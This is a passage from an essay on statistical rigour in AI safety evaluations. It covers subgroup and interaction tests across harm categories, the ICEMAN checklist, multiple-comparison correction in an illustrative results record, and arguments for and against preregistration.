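*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers choose subgroups in advance, use interaction tests instead of testing each subgroup separately, and keep planned analyses apart from exploratory ones. This advice applies equally well to benchmark slices, although the paper covers studies that randomly give some people access to AI and compare how they perform, and excludes those that use only benchmarks. Nobody has yet tested whether following its 33 guidelines improves research.

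According to the guidelines, an interaction test needs about four times the sample of a test for the overall effect. With two equal subgroups, each subgroup's estimate has twice the variance of the overall estimate, so the difference between them has four times the variance. The difference between one harm category and the other 39 has about 41 times the variance of the overall change, so detecting a difference of the same size takes about 41 times as many prompts.

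Medicine also has a checklist for judging subgroup claims, called ICEMAN. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, collected 36 possible criteria from 150 publications, and a panel of 15 narrowed them down. For a single trial, there are five main questions:

1. Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference in advance?
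2. Does earlier evidence support the difference?
3. Does an interaction test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
4. Did the researchers test only a few characteristics, or allow for the number they tested?
5. If the characteristic is continuous, like age, did they avoid arbitrary cutoffs?

Each question has four possible answers, and the question about the p-value counts no more than the others. The user then rates the claim's overall credibility from very low (less than a 25% chance that the difference is real) to high (more than 75%).

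The accompanying manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (2020), shows why the first question matters. In the first large trial of aspirin after a transient ischemic attack (a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain), aspirin seemed to prevent strokes in men but not in women. The investigators had not predicted a difference in that direction. Many doctors withheld aspirin from women for years, until later studies failed to find the difference.

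An evaluator who noticed a gain on fraud prompts only after seeing the results would do badly on the first question. The third and fourth questions need some adaptation. ICEMAN's strongest evidence against chance is an interaction p-value of 0.005 or less, but among 40 categories, at least one would reach that level by chance about 18% of the time. The fourth question may not reveal this problem, because it is about the number of characteristics, and harm category is a single characteristic with 40 values. The manual advises users to look for other sources of multiplicity. A simple solution is to test once whether the gain varies at all among the 40 categories.

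Schandelmaier and colleagues say their thresholds are arbitrary and the questions may not cover algorithms that search for subgroups. They also don't know whether highly rated claims replicate more often, and doubt there will ever be enough replications to find out.

### A record for the 40-category example

The record below uses invented results of the kind that chance often produces when nothing has changed.

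| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models | Old and new versions, with exact identifiers, settings and test dates |
| Prompts | 2,000, with 50 in each of 40 harm categories |
| Planned comparison | Overall unsafe rate, using scorer A |
| Other comparisons tried | All 40 categories, using scorer A and then scorer B |
| How the evaluator chose the slice | Fraud under scorer A had the largest of the 80 gains |
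| Family | 80 tests for gains; deteriorations go through a separate, looser screen |
| Overall result | Unsafe responses fell from 201 to 197, a gain of 0.2 points (95% interval −1.7 to 2.1) |
| Variation among the 40 categories | p = 0.4 in a single test, using scorer A |
| Raw result for fraud | Unsafe responses fell from 9 to 2 out of 50, a gain of 14 points (95% interval 0 to 27; one-sided p = 0.03) |
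| Corrected result for fraud | p = 1; interval −9 to 36 points |
| Result on new fraud prompts | Unsafe responses fell from 35 to 33 out of 340, a gain of 0.6 points (95% interval −3.9 to 5.1; one-sided p = 0.4) |
| Source of the new prompts | Ten people who had not seen the old prompts or the results |
| Wording the evidence permits | "We found no clear change overall. Fraud showed the largest of 80 gains, but we found no clear improvement on 340 new fraud prompts." |
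| Wording it does not permit | "The new version is safer on fraud" or "The two versions are equally safe on fraud" |

The raw p-value comes from the coin-toss test described earlier. The two versions got different labels on 11 fraud prompts, and nine of those favored the new version. Eleven fair coin tosses would give nine or more heads about 3% of the time. Multiplying this by 80 gives more than 1, so the corrected p-value is 1. The intervals for the original fraud prompts use Bonett and Price's formula.

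The results on the new prompts do not establish that the versions are equally safe, because the interval is too wide to rule out a deterioration of more than 2 points. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, so the interval should be somewhat wider if the ten authors' habits affected the results.

If the new version had given only 17 unsafe responses out of 340 on the new prompts, the gain would be 5.3 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 9.3. The evaluator could then say that the new version is safer on fraud by about 5 points. It would still be wrong to report the original 14 points or average the two results, because selection inflated the first one. If the evaluator had written no new prompts, the record should describe the fraud result as exploratory.

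The full ledger behind this summary page should have a row for every comparison, with the slice, scorer, number of prompts and both versions' unsafe responses, so that a reader can recalculate the correction for a different family of comparisons. For a claimed vulnerability, the evaluator should also record how many attempts they made.

### Objections

Nobody can preregister a test for a failure they have not imagined, and some important discoveries come from unplanned exploration. Vaccaro replies that preregistration allows exploration. Researchers can report a surprising result as exploratory and confirm it in a separate study. An evaluator who finds a dangerous response should still tell the developer immediately. The exploratory label matters only for claims about how common the failure is or which topics it affects most.

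A ledger can also be incomplete. An evaluator could try 40 categories privately, pick the best and preregister a test of that one on the same prompts. Vaccaro's template requires a pilot history partly for this reason, but Vaccaro concedes that people can lie. Automatic ledgers prevent forgetting, but they do not record tests run outside the system. Horton and colleagues had argued that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro answers that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary, because they make hidden searches easy.

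Cheap experiments are a good reason to keep a record of what the evaluator tried, but they also make it practical to run a new test. If an outside group writes fresh prompts after the evaluator has registered the claim, the new result does not depend on whether that record was complete. Publishing only the code is a weaker safeguard, since it shows how the evaluator obtained the final result but not what they tried before.

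A detailed record might help attackers. Readers don't need the text of a jailbreak to count comparisons, so an evaluator can publish the numbers and give the prompts only to an auditor. The evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt file, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file, so that the auditor can later check that the prompts are the original ones. If even the name of the weakest category is sensitive, the evaluator can record it now and publish it after the developer has fixed the problem.

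A developer benefits from reporting favorable slices, and filling in a form does not remove that incentive. Under the trial guidelines, researchers disclose who controlled the design, analysis and publication, and whether they received support from a company whose product they tested. The guidelines also distinguish between disclosing what was done, sharing the data, having an independent party verify it, and repeating the study. Disclosure is not enough when a developer makes a claim about its own model. An outsider should at least check that the plan predates the data, the ledger matches the computer logs, and the code produces the published figures.

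### Does preregistration change what researchers report?

The evidence that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results is more mixed than Vaccaro suggests. One of the three papers Vaccaro cites, a 2024 comparison of psychology studies by van den Akker and colleagues, found neither difference, although the preregistered studies typically had larger samples. Another compared the standard psychology literature with Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist. Any difference may arise partly because journals can't favor positive results when they accept Registered Reports. Researchers also usually choose whether to preregister, and those who do may be more careful in other ways.

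A more certain benefit of preregistration is that readers can compare the plan with the published results, as they can with Gringras's study of scaffolds.
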